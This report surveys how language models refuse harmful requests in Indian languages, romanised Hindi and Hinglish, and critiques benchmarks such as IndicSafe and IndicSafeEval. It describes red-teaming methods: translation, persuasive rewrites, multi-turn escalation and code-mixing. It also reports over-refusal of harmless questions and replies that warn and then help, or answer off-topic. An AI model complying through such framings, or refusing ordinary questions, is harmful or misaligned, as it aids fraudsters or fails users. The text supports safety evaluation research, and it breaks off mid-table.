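# Safety behaviour of language models in code-mixed and regional Indian languages

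## Indian languages, scripts and the measurement of model safety

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train their models to decline requests for help with fraud, violence and other serious harm, and they do most of that training and testing in English. Many people in India write to these assistants in Hindi, in a regional language such as Tamil, Odia or Punjabi, or in a mix of an Indian language and English typed in Latin letters. A model that declines a harmful request in English may not decline it in those forms, and a model that recognises a scam message in English may miss the same message in Hindi. Both abilities matter for people's everyday finances because most digital payments in India run over the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), an instant bank-transfer system that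 fraudsters also use.

### Language, script and mixing

Suppose a bank customer wants to know an account balance. The question can take at least four forms.

| Form | The question |
|---|---|
| English | How much money is in my account? |
| Hindi in Devanagari, its native script | मेरे खाते में कितने पैसे हैं? |
| Romanised Hindi | Mere khate mein kitne paise hain? |
| Hinglish | Mere account mein kitna balance hai? |

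The Devanagari and romanised Hindi versions differ only in script. The romanised Hindi and Hinglish versions both use Latin script, but Hinglish replaces two Hindi nouns with English ones. The grammar remains Hindi (*kitne* becomes *kitna* because *balance* is singular). English and Devanagari Hindi differ in both language and script, so a researcher who finds that a model does worse on Devanagari prompts than on English ones cannot tell which difference is responsible. Comparing Devanagari Hindi with Hinglish confounds script with code-mixing.

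Romanised Hindi keeps the vocabulary, grammar and social register of Hindi, as Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Invisible Gap*, although it can look like English at a glance. It has no fixed spelling. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) lists *sampoorn* and *samporan* among the spellings of one word meaning "complete", and Urdu speakers spell the word in the same ways.

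Code-mixed text does not need to contain Latin letters. The balance question could also be written मेरे अकाउंट में कितना बैलेंस है?, with "account" and "balance" in Devanagari. Language Log's *Code-mixed headline* discusses an Indian social media post from April 2026 that mixes languages in this way. Apart from proper names, its main words are the English "rally", "look" and "viral" in Devanagari, and Hindi contributes little more than the postpositions. Software that looks for Latin letters misses such mixing. *BaatCheet* (2026), a collection of dialogues in Indian languages, reports a code-mixing rate of about 20%, measured with such a tool, and calls the figure a significant underestimate. Srivastava, Bali and Choudhury had already observed in *Understanding Script-Mixing* that most research on code-mixing assumed a single script.

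Linguists often describe code-mixing as one language supplying the grammatical frame, including pronouns and postpositions, while the other supplies nouns, verbs and other content words. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) applies this description mechanically, using a bilingual dictionary to replace Hindi content words with English ones because natural Hinglish questions and answers could not be obtained. Real speakers are less predictable, and Choudhary, Jindal and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Model Human Linguistic Variation?* that a Hinglish speaker can use either a Hindi verb or an English verb followed by *karna* ("do"), and that nobody has fully explained the choice.

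The amount of mixing also matters. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses test prompts in Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil at three intensities of mixing, labelled 25%, 50% and 75%. The three sets averaged 0.25, 0.29 and 0.36 on the index it uses to measure mixing. They are in the right order, but the most heavily mixed set is much closer to the lightest than a label of 75% would lead readers to expect.

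Script affects a language model's input because a component called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words in English and fragments of words in Hindi. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares the same Wikipedia text in native script and in romanised form. With cl100k_base, an older OpenAI tokeniser, the romanised version needed 0.25 to 0.53 times as many tokens as the native-script version. With the tokeniser of Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages, it needed 1.55 to 1.86 times as many. These counts show that two models can receive the same words split very differently, though they do not measure how well either model understands them.

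Some evidence suggests that the three changes have separate effects, but it comes from tests of knowledge and medical judgement, not refusal. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency* (Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues) tested nine open-weight models on the same factual questions in English, in Indian languages and in code-mixed form. Accuracy in the native language was as much as 50 percentage points below English, but it came within about 5 points when the questions mixed in English words. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models judged the urgency of 453 medical prompts, each translated into native script and romanised text for five Indian languages and Nepali. A combined accuracy score was on average 5.4 points lower for the romanised versions, although the medical content was identical.

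Studies of working products seldom separate things so neatly. Hazarika, Rajpoot and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Conversational AI for Financial Assistance*, tried an English-only investment assistant on queries in Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati and code-mixed text, and task success dropped by 20 to 45% against English. That range covers all the non-English queries at once, so it is no guide to how much of the loss came from the language and how much from the mixing. (They later closed the gap by having a model rewrite each query in English before the system chose a tool to answer it.)

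### How common mixing and romanised typing are

The best recent figures on romanised typing come from a single health service, run by an Indian charity that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn care over WhatsApp. Khullar and colleagues, who worked with the charity, report that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. Romanisation was less common in some other languages. In their test sample of 3,153 messages, it accounted for 64% of Punjabi messages (227 of 356), 45% of Kannada (210 of 463) and 39% of Marathi (165 of 418). Hindi speakers have typed in Latin letters for years. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study of code-mixed social media in which 93% of native Hindi speakers' posts were in Latin letters and 3% in Devanagari.

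Code-mixing is harder to count, partly for the reasons above. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi analysed 260,000 posts by 17,000 X users and concluded that more than 34% prefer Hinglish, according to The Assam Tribune's *'Hinglish' helps users engage more effectively with a broader audience*. X users are not representative of the country, and people may write differently in public posts than when they ask a chatbot a question.

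India had 958 million internet users in 2025, according to an industry survey reported in The Free Press Journal's *India's Internet User Base Crosses 950 Million In 2025* (2026). In the previous year's edition of the survey, 98% of users consumed content in Indian languages (Convergence India, 2025). Over half of ChatGPT's active users worldwide now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), although the most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. None of these figures gives the share of Indian chatbot prompts that are code-mixed or romanised.

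### How safety training produces refusals

Developers build a chat assistant in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it English. It picks up grammar and facts, including some that could help a person commit a crime, but has not yet learned to refuse requests consistently. Developers then fine-tune it on example requests paired with the replies they want, including refusals of harmful requests. In a further stage, people, or another model following written guidelines, compare alternative replies to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. They should prefer refusals to harmful answers, and helpful answers to needless refusals. Testers then try to provoke harmful replies, which is called red-teaming, and developers turn the failures they find into new training examples.

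Through this process, the model learns a tendency from examples, not a rule such as "if the request concerns fraud, decline". How far the tendency carries over to another language depends on whether the model treats the new wording as the same kind of request, which researchers have to test.

English dominates the examples because it has the most text online, developers tend to write their guidelines in it, and most public safety datasets are in it. Even Indian-language training text can begin as English. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes translating English documents into Indian languages and then using a model to convert some of the translations into Latin letters. Such text teaches vocabulary and script, but its subject matter still comes from the English documents. Some developers are trying to correct the balance. Anthropic describes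 a company-wide effort to gather better training data in ten Indian languages and reports that its models improved. Its stated aim is better fluency and performance, which does not necessarily make refusals more reliable.

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups found that language models were less likely to refuse harmful requests when these were translated out of English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one set of harmlessness scores from that period, in which an early version of ChatGPT scored 99.0 in English, 81.7 in Hindi and 62.6 in Bengali. Developers have long since replaced the models of that generation.

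Yong and colleagues surveyed the safety research itself. They searched the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops from 2020 to 2024 for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety", read nearly 300 papers, discarded the 28% that were about something else, and recorded which languages the rest studied. For 2024, they counted 118 English-only papers and 35 others. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

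Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap between English and other languages in safety research. Measured in number of papers, it grew from 5 in 2020 to 83 in 2024. By their count, the share of papers that looked beyond English was 24% in 2023 and 23% in 2024, so the imbalance held steady while the field grew. Of 24 leading models with a published system report, 20 supported many languages and only 5 reported safety training and red-teaming in more than one. The survey stops at the end of 2024 and leaves out machine-learning conferences, so it is a better guide to the field's starting point than to its current state.

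### The measures

Studies of refusals and of scam detection share a small stock of terms. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A reply that declines a request and gives no help with it | A model declines 90 of 100 harmful requests: a refusal rate of 90% |
| Over-refusal | Refusing a harmless request | It also declines 6 of 100 ordinary banking questions: 6% |
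| Attack success rate | Share of test prompts that draw a harmful reply, as each study defines harmful | 7 of the 100 harmful requests get real help: 7% |
| Judge model | A language model that labels another model's replies as safe, unsafe or refused | It labels 1,000 replies; people check 100 and agree with 88 of the labels |
| Guard model | A separate classifier that checks prompts or replies for harmful content | It blocks 80 of 100 harmful prompts before the assistant answers |
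| Kappa | Agreement between two labellers after allowing for chance; 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level | Labellers agree on 80% of items where chance would give 50%: kappa 0.6 |
| False positive rate | Share of legitimate messages wrongly flagged as scams | A detector flags 19 of 950 legitimate messages: 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are scams | It flags 59 messages, of which 40 are scams: 68% |
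| Recall | Share of scams that the detector flags | It catches 40 of 50 scams: 80% |

Refusal rate and attack success rate do not always add up to 100%. In the example, 3 of the 100 replies neither refuse nor help. The model may have misread the question or produced nonsense, and both are more likely in a language it handles badly. A low attack success rate in such a language can therefore result from poor command of the language rather than caution.

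Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. When Khullar and colleagues had a second set of people label 200 of their medical messages, the two sets of labels matched 87.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.74. Kappa falls furthest below the observed agreement when one label is very common. If two labellers each mark 95% of replies as safe, they will agree on about 90.5% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16.

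Precision depends on the share of messages that are scams. If the detector in the table screened 1,000 messages containing 5 scams instead of 50, with the same recall and false positive rate, it would catch 4 scams and wrongly flag about 20 legitimate messages. Its precision would fall from 68% to about 17%. Test sets usually contain a far higher share of scams than a real inbox, so precision measured on a test set rarely matches precision on a phone.

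### A UPI payment

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) operates UPI. The payer usually starts a payment by scanning a QR code or entering the recipient's phone number or UPI address in an app. The recipient, such as a merchant, can also start one by sending a "collect request", which the payer accepts or declines. Either way, the payer approves the transfer with a secret PIN, which has four or six digits according to Paytm's *How does the UPI payment system work?*. Nobody needs to enter a PIN to receive money. UPI runs on the Immediate Payment Service, a bank-to-bank network that operates day and night, so the money arrives at once and the payer has no time to reconsider.

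Indian statistics count in lakh (100,000) and crore (10,000,000). *Payment System Indicators*, from India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), lists 216,347 lakh (21.6 billion) UPI payments for December 2025. These made up 86% of all digital payments by number and averaged about ₹1,290 each. Transfers will probably stay fast, because the RBI's draft rules of 23 November 2026 dropped an earlier proposal for a compulsory one-hour cooling period, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). The draft would let customers name a trusted person who must approve transfers above a limit the customer chooses, but this option does not cover UPI.

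## Refusals when the same request is translated into Indian languages

Researchers test whether a model still refuses a request in another language by translating the request and sending every version to the same model. This keeps the topic and the degree of harm roughly constant while changing the language and usually the script. Results range from five models that refused every harmful request to models that helped with three-quarters of them. Much of this variation comes from differences in the requests, the models and the number of prompts.

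### Ten models in twelve languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. The team wrote 500 English prompts, which native speakers translated into Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Gujarati, Punjabi, Nepali and Urdu, keeping the intent rather than the literal wording. Bilingual reviewers checked 720 of the 6,000 translations and replaced 28. Most of the prompts concern caste, religion, politics, health rumours and other subjects where harm takes a local form. Only 51 ask for instructions for illegal or violent acts, so the set tests judgement on sensitive topics more than refusals to help criminals. Another 125 are harmless control questions, such as the name of a state capital, and 45 are deliberately tricky or ambiguous.

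Ten models responded to every prompt in every language, producing 60,000 replies. The judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, labelled 50.5% of them safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refused and 12.4% ambiguous. These rates varied greatly between models.

| Model (developer) | Safe % | Unsafe % | Refused % | Ambiguous % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 83.7 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 78.7 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
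| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.4 | 2.6 | 27.1 | 10.0 |
| Command A (Cohere) | 59.2 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 58.5 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 56.9 | 7.6 | 22.1 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 56.4 | 8.7 | 22.7 | 12.2 |
| Command R (Cohere) | 33.8 | 33.5 | 11.2 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 (Mistral) | 12.9 | 45.5 | 35.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen1.5 7B (Alibaba) | 4.6 | 49.5 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

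Half of all the unsafe replies came from the two 7B models, which are small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Without them, the unsafe share falls from 18.7% to 11.5%. Grok-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 both gave very few unsafe replies, but Claude refused more than twice as often as Grok-3.

The judge's instructions defined a safe reply as one that is correct, harmless or an appropriate refusal, and an unsafe reply as one that is harmful, offensive or factually wrong. The "safe" label therefore overlaps with the separate "refusal" label, and a reply can be labelled "unsafe" just for a factual error. The published examples include two Kannada replies to requests for help with a crime. One condemned the act and was labelled "safe", while the other declined to help and was labelled "refusal".

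A quarter of the prompts were harmless, yet only 4.6% of Qwen1.5's replies counted as safe. Even if all of those safe replies answered harmless questions, the model would have handled only about 18% of the harmless questions properly. It could not reliably answer easy questions in these languages, so its low score reflects poor ability at least as much as a failure of safety training.

Results differed less between languages than between models. Replies in Hindi and Marathi were more often safe and less often ambiguous, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more ambiguous replies and more refusals. Qwen1.5 in Odia had the highest share of ambiguous replies, at 53.8%. Larger models also gave many ambiguous replies in Odia, with 38.2% for Command A and 35.4% for Llama 3.3.

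Some of that ambiguity may come from the set-up. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri capped every reply at 200 tokens, and replies in an Indian script reach the cap after fewer words if the tokeniser splits the script into many fragments. A reply that stops mid-sentence looks unclear to a judge, and one published Kannada example was labelled "ambiguous" partly because it was incomplete. The study's tokeniser check found no unreadable characters in any of the twelve languages, but it used two general-purpose tokenisers rather than those of the tested models, and it did not measure how many replies hit the cap.

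Pattnayak and Chowdhuri reported that models refused 4 to 9% of harmless questions on average, but the rate was much higher for a few combinations of model and language. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% in Punjabi (77 of 125), Qwen1.5 refused 33.6% in Hindi, and Mistral refused 30.4% in Bengali. These two 7B models account for nine of the ten worst combinations. The other is Llama 4 in Telugu, which refused 23.2% of harmless questions. Llama 4 had one of the best overall safety records in the study and refused only 12.2% of all prompts across the twelve languages.

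### What 12.8% agreement means

The headline result of *IndicSafe* is that only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in all twelve languages from the same model. A prompt counts as a disagreement if even one of its twelve labels differs, so this result does not support Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's conclusion that identical prompts draw different judgements in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes.

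Suppose that each prompt has a usual label for a given model, and that the label in each language matches it with probability *p*, independently of the other languages. The chance that all twelve match is *p*¹², which is about 12.3% if *p* is 0.84 and about 12.9% if *p* is 0.843. A match rate of about 84% therefore reproduces the headline figure almost exactly. At that rate, the label differs from the usual one in about two of the twelve languages on average.

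| Chance that one label matches the usual one | Both of 2 languages match | All 6 match | All 12 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 74% | 54% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% | 28% |
| 84% | 71% | 35% | 12% |
| 70% | 49% | 12% | 1% |

In the 84% row, when a person asks the same thing in two languages, the two labels agree at least 71% of the time, so changing the language changes the label in fewer than 30% of cases, not 90%. For the same behaviour, agreement would have been 35% on a benchmark with six languages and less than 2% on one with 24.

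Assuming independence understates the drift, because easy prompts get the same label in every language while borderline ones get several. The very stable prompts raise the all-twelve figure, so the same figure is compatible with more drift among the rest. If 12% of prompts always got one label and the remainder matched their usual label 70% of the time, the all-twelve figure would again be about 13%, but the average match would be 74%, and about three labels in twelve would differ from the usual one. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also publish a consistency score for each model, from 58.0% for Mistral 7B to 84.8% for Grok-3, with an average of 69%. If the score is the share of labels that match a prompt's usual one, between three and four labels in twelve differ for the average model. The headline figure is compatible with moderate drift, and the other figures suggest moderate drift in the better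 models and heavy drift in the weaker ones.

Even Grok-3's consistency score of 84.8% needs some discounting, because the judge labelled 83.7% of its replies safe. A label that common would produce a score almost as high by itself.

A difference in labels between languages doesn't always reflect a change in the model's behaviour. A polite refusal that the judge labels "safe" in Tamil and "refusal" in Urdu counts as a disagreement, although the user got no harmful help either time. The judge also makes errors, and its kappa with human annotators ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. A model that behaved the same way in every language would also score about 12.8% if the judge mislabelled 16% of its replies at random.

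Replies can also be less safe in English than in regional Indian languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri open with a question about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes. The judge labelled the replies "unsafe" in English and Hindi and "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. These labels apply to the replies, not the prompts, so the models did worse on this question in English and Hindi. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri nevertheless present the result as evidence that a user can get round safety controls by switching language.

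All ten models got the same label for the same prompt and language in only 0.35% of cases. By the same arithmetic, this corresponds to each label matching the most common one about 57% of the time. On this measure, changing the model affects the outcome more than changing the language does.

### Comparing Indian languages with English

All 60,000 replies in *IndicSafe* are to prompts in Indian languages, so readers can use its published rates to compare those languages with one another but not with English. Three other studies include an English baseline.

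The most careful labelling comes from a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada, led by Singapore's institute. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, of which Telugu was the only Indian one. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions, though some languages received only part of it. A judge model labelled each reply as acceptable or not, and people then reviewed the labels and overruled the model where they disagreed.

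Vij and colleagues report results for two models under the names Model A and Model B. On average, 85.1% of Model A's replies and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable, and acceptability in every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of that in English. Prompts that tried to override instructions caused the most problems, especially outside English. On privacy, however, acceptability in English was about 8% below the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B. More than 80% of the mismatches between English and another language reflected differences in what the model wrote rather than differences between annotators, which is good evidence that drift exists.

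In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap for some Indian languages and almost none for Hindi. Their benchmark, CompositeHarm, has 280 prompts, half from a collection of adversarial attacks and half from one about harmful real-world situations. They machine-translated the prompts into five Indian languages, and student reviewers fluent in each language corrected the translations. They tested three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Another Llama model classified each reply by whether it was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The table gives the average over the three models, with the remainder calculated from the other two columns.

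| Language | Refused % | Harmful reply % | Neither % |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3 | 4.7 | 56.0 |
| Hindi | 43.8 | 6.1 | 50.1 |
| Marathi | 40.7 | 10.4 | 48.9 |
| Assamese | 29.9 | 10.2 | 59.9 |
| Gujarati | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.0 |
| Kannada | 21.4 | 21.1 | 57.5 |

The three models refused slightly more often in Hindi than in English. They also gave more harmful replies in Hindi, about 51 out of 840 compared with 39 out of 840 in English, but chance could easily produce that gap. They gave harmful replies about twice as often in Marathi and Assamese as in English, and more than four times as often in Gujarati and Kannada. Llama-3-8B gave harmful replies to over 45% of the Gujarati and Kannada prompts, accounting for at least two-thirds of all harmful replies in each language. GPT-OSS 20B refused over two-thirds of harmful requests on average and rarely produced anything harmful.

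Shukla and colleagues describe a "complete collapse" of safety in Indian languages, but they compare their results with refusal rates above 80% for English, French, Spanish and German from a different study. Their own English refusal rate was 39.3%, so most of the apparent collapse was already present in English. Measured against that rate, the loss is little or none in Hindi, moderate in Marathi and Assamese, and serious in Gujarati and Kannada.

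In both studies, prompts built to defeat safeguards drew more harmful replies outside English than straightforward ones did. Shukla and colleagues found that harmful replies rose most steeply on the adversarial half of CompositeHarm. A much larger study tested adversarial prompts strong enough to succeed in English as well.

### Plain requests and persuasive ones

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) started from 300 harmful questions in ten categories, including fraud, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. A language model rewrote each question in six persuasive styles, based on research into how people influence one another, keeping the harmful aim but making the request sound more reasonable. This produced 1,800 English prompts, and machine translation into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi added 7,200 more. Native speakers checked 50 translations per language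 and rated the preservation of meaning at 4.8 or higher out of 5.

Five open-weight models answered, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each reply from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the six styles. The English column is the average of the rates Mondal and colleagues list for each style.

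| Model | English % | Hindi % | Bengali % | Marathi % | Punjabi % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M 24B | 50.3 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.4 | 75.3 | 81.7 | 74.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.9 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3-Nanda-10B | 50.3 | 68.3 | 26.1 | 37.7 | 23.2 |
| Average | 66.2 | 72.3 | 66.4 | 66.5 | 58.6 |

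These attack success rates are very high, including in English. On average, the English rate is about the same as the Bengali and Marathi rates, and the Punjabi rate is lower. Gemma 3 was more vulnerable in English than in any of the Indian languages. Sarvam-M, which the Indian company Sarvam built for Indian users, is the clearest case in the table of a model whose safety behaviour works better in English. Attacks on it succeeded 17 to 24 percentage points more often in the Indian languages than in English.

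When Mondal and colleagues asked three of the models the original questions without persuasion, the models were clearly safer in English. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 27% of these plain questions in English and to more than 60% in Marathi and Punjabi. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 showed similar trends. Across the Indian languages, persuasion raised the rate of harmful replies by 31.6 percentage points for Gemma 3, 39.1 for Qwen3 and only 11.0 for Llama. Llama's rate had less room to rise because it already averaged about 58% on plain questions in those languages. In English, persuasion raised Llama's rate by about 40 points, from 27% to 67%.

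These figures help to explain why studies disagree about whether models are safer in English. Models tend to recognise harm in plain requests better when the request is in English. When a request is persuasive enough, they fail to recognise the harm in any language, so the gap closes because performance in English gets worse.

The definition of harm also raises the rates. Mondal and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it broke the usage policy of the model's developer, and their categories include political lobbying and tailored financial advice. Such requests can break a policy without looking dangerous, so models have less reason to refuse them. Political lobbying had some of the highest success rates for both plain and persuasive prompts. Success rates for fraud were below average in every Indian language but still concerning, at 65.4% in Hindi, 61.7% in Bengali, 56.0% in Marathi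 and 48.1% in Punjabi.

In a sample of 100 replies per language, the judge counted an average of 73% as successful attacks, while human annotators counted 67%. Correcting for a difference of that size would not change the main result.

### When weak language skills look like caution

In the persuasive test, Nanda, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English, had an attack success rate of 68.3% in Hindi, the Indian language it knows best. Its rates were much lower in Bengali (26.1%) and Punjabi (23.2%), which can make Nanda look like the safest model in the test. Hindi has the highest average in the table because of Nanda's result. Among the other four models, Bengali has the highest average, and Hindi's is just below Marathi's. Mondal and colleagues suggest that low rates in Punjabi and Marathi may reflect weaker fluency.

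A separate comparison, in which a model ranked Qwen3's replies to the same prompts by how harmful they were, supports the fluency explanation. In the illegal-activity and physical-harm categories, the Punjabi reply ranked as the least harmful of the four about 95% of the time. Qwen3's attack success rate in Punjabi was still 73.5%, so most of its replies were harmful, but less so than its replies in Bengali or Hindi. Fluency cannot be the whole explanation, because Nanda clearly refused 59.5% of the Bengali prompts and 55.0% of the Punjabi ones, but only 15.0% of the Hindi ones. It is unclear why a model would refuse more in languages it barely knows.

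The Telugu part of the joint exercise shows how a model's weak command of a language affects a safety test. Canada's institute contributed the analysis, which relied on corrected machine translations and the labels of one native speaker. One of the two models replied in English to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts. Both models mixed Telugu with English in some replies, and some replies also contained stray words in Devanagari, Cyrillic or Chinese characters. When asked about a fictional pupil at a Japanese school, one model garbled the pupil's name and school into "Bank High School". It correctly declined to share private information, but it had not understood the question.

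The annotator marked many replies as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the prompt. The Canadian team argues that the safest answer to most of the Telugu prompts would have been to admit that the model did not understand the language well enough, but the models almost never did this.

Telugu also had the second-highest rate of disagreement between the judge model and the human annotator, at 15.0% of cases, after Japanese at 18.9%. One prompt asked about running an advertising campaign with a faked video of a company's spokesperson. Both models refused the English version but answered the Telugu version at length, in English. One reply set out a procedure followed by a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted it because of that section. Across the whole exercise, the most common reason for disagreement was a reply that gave a warning and then helped.

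CompositeHarm contains the same kind of evasion. Asked in Kannada about writing a phishing email, one model replied that Kannada is a Dravidian language and that Karnataka is known for its silk and sandalwood. Shukla and colleagues argue that such replies make up a large grey area, neither refusal nor harm, which grows when prompts are not in English. Their figures do not show this growth, since the grey area's share was 56.0% in both English and Gujarati and lower in Hindi and Marathi. It is probably large partly because half of the benchmark came from a collection designed for models that read images as well as text. Shukla and colleagues note that those prompts mostly drew confused replies and contributed little to the refusal and attack rates.

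A model's command of a language affects refusals in two ways. It has to understand a harmful request to refuse it, which may be why direct requests are refused more often in Hindi than in Kannada or Gujarati. It also has to write the language well to give useful help, which may be why persuasive requests succeed more often in Hindi and Bengali than in Punjabi. A study that mixes direct and adversarial prompts can find either pattern, depending on the proportion of each.

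### A perfect score from five prompts

Results from *Inspect India Evals* (2026) appear to contradict all of this. The test suite, published under the name of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, includes a module on harmful requests in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. The requests cover cybercrime, communal violence, financial fraud, misinformation, harassment and deepfakes. All five models tested (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B, Sarvam-M 24B, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Llama 3.1 8B) refused every request.

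The score is based on only five prompts per model, because the published run was a pilot that stopped after five. The module's full set is far larger, although its size is uncertain. The description gives 50 prompts in each of five languages, which would make 250, but elsewhere gives a total of 200. There is almost no evidence for the claim of full refusal "across all tested Indic languages", because five prompts could cover all five languages only with one prompt in each, and the results do not show which languages the prompts were in.

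Five refusals out of five are weak evidence even about a single language. A model that refuses 87% of such requests would refuse all five about half the time, and one that refuses only 55% would do so one time in twenty. Pooling the 25 refusals from all five models does not fix this if every model received the same five prompts. The authors say their sample is too small for firm comparisons and recommend at least 50 prompts per task.

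Small numbers alone cannot explain the difference. Llama 3.1 8B was also tested in *IndicSafeEval*, where it gave harmful replies to about 58% of plain questions in four Indian languages. At that rate, it would have little more than a 1% chance of answering five prompts without a harmful reply. The topics probably explain some of the difference, because requests about hacking or communal violence are easier to recognise as harmful than the political and financial questions that raised Llama's failure rate.

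Scoring may also account for some of it. *Inspect India Evals* uses keyword matching for clear cases and passes the rest to a small judge model. Keyword matching can count a reply as a refusal because it contains an apology or a warning, even if the reply then helps. Replies of this kind misled the judge in the joint exercise.

The same suite has a harder module in which an attacker builds up to a harmful request over three turns. In five tests per model again, Gemma 2 and Sarvam-M resisted four attempts, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 resisted three, and DeepSeek-R1 resisted two. This is consistent with the larger studies, in which models refused direct requests more often than adversarial ones. With so few tests, even the largest difference between models, four out of five versus two out of five, could easily be due to chance.

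The studies also differ in the age of the models they tested, which limits what they can show about the assistants people use in December 2026. Most of the tested models are small open-weight systems or date from 2024 and early 2025. In *IndicSafe*, newer versions did better. Cohere's Command R, from August 2024, gave unsafe replies 33.5% of the time, while its Command A, from March 2025, did so 12.9% of the time. Meta's Llama 4 gave unsafe replies slightly less often than the two older Llama models and refused about half as often, so its improvement did not come from refusing more.

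Model size also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from that of model age. Mondal and colleagues repeated their physical-harm prompts with Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o mini. Across the four Indian languages, persuasion succeeded 46.8% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B and 46.1% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B on the same category. Llama-3.3-70B was most vulnerable in Bengali (53.9%) and least vulnerable in Punjabi (39.4%). GPT-4o mini had nearly the same rate in Bengali (52.7%) and Punjabi (52.2%), but a much lower rate in Hindi (34.8%).

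## Refusals when Hindi and English are mixed in one sentence

Many people in India write in Hinglish, which translating a whole request into Hindi doesn't reproduce. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of refusals in such text. The researchers, from the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur and Microsoft, gave three small open-weight models English prompts and mixed versions of them in ten languages, including Hindi and Bengali. The first version of the paper came out in May 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026.

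*A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of research on code-mixing, summarises the result as a rise in attack success from 9% to 69%. Those figures are averages over ten languages for one of the three models, Microsoft's Phi, which had the largest rise. The average for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 27.8% to 49.1%.

### How the prompts were built and scored

In the Hindi set of mixed prompts, Hindi supplies the grammatical structure and about 60% of the content, and English supplies the rest. A harmless sentence with these proportions is *Meri red bicycle gayab hai* ("My red bicycle is missing"), which has three Hindi words and two English ones. The published Hindi examples are in Latin letters, so the mixed prompts differ from the English ones in romanised spelling as well as vocabulary and grammar.

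Banerjee and colleagues generated these sentences instead of collecting them from speakers, and some are odd. One harmless example, about tourism in Japan, is in Hinglish, although it should combine Japanese grammar with English words.

The generic test set has 814 prompts on subjects that people in most cultures would recognise as harmful, such as corruption, extremism and violence. The second, culture-specific set has about 30 prompts per culture on local sensitivities, such as caste discrimination for Hindi. Most of the published examples are loaded questions that invite a prejudiced answer about a group of people. GPT-4o was given the cultural context and judged whether each reply broke norms of cultural respect, safety or neutrality. A high attack success rate here therefore means that a model often went along with prejudice, which is only indirect evidence about whether it would help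 with a crime such as fraud.

### The Hindi results

Attack success rose in all six Hindi comparisons.

| Model | Generic, English % | Generic, mixed % | Culture-specific, English % | Culture-specific, mixed % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
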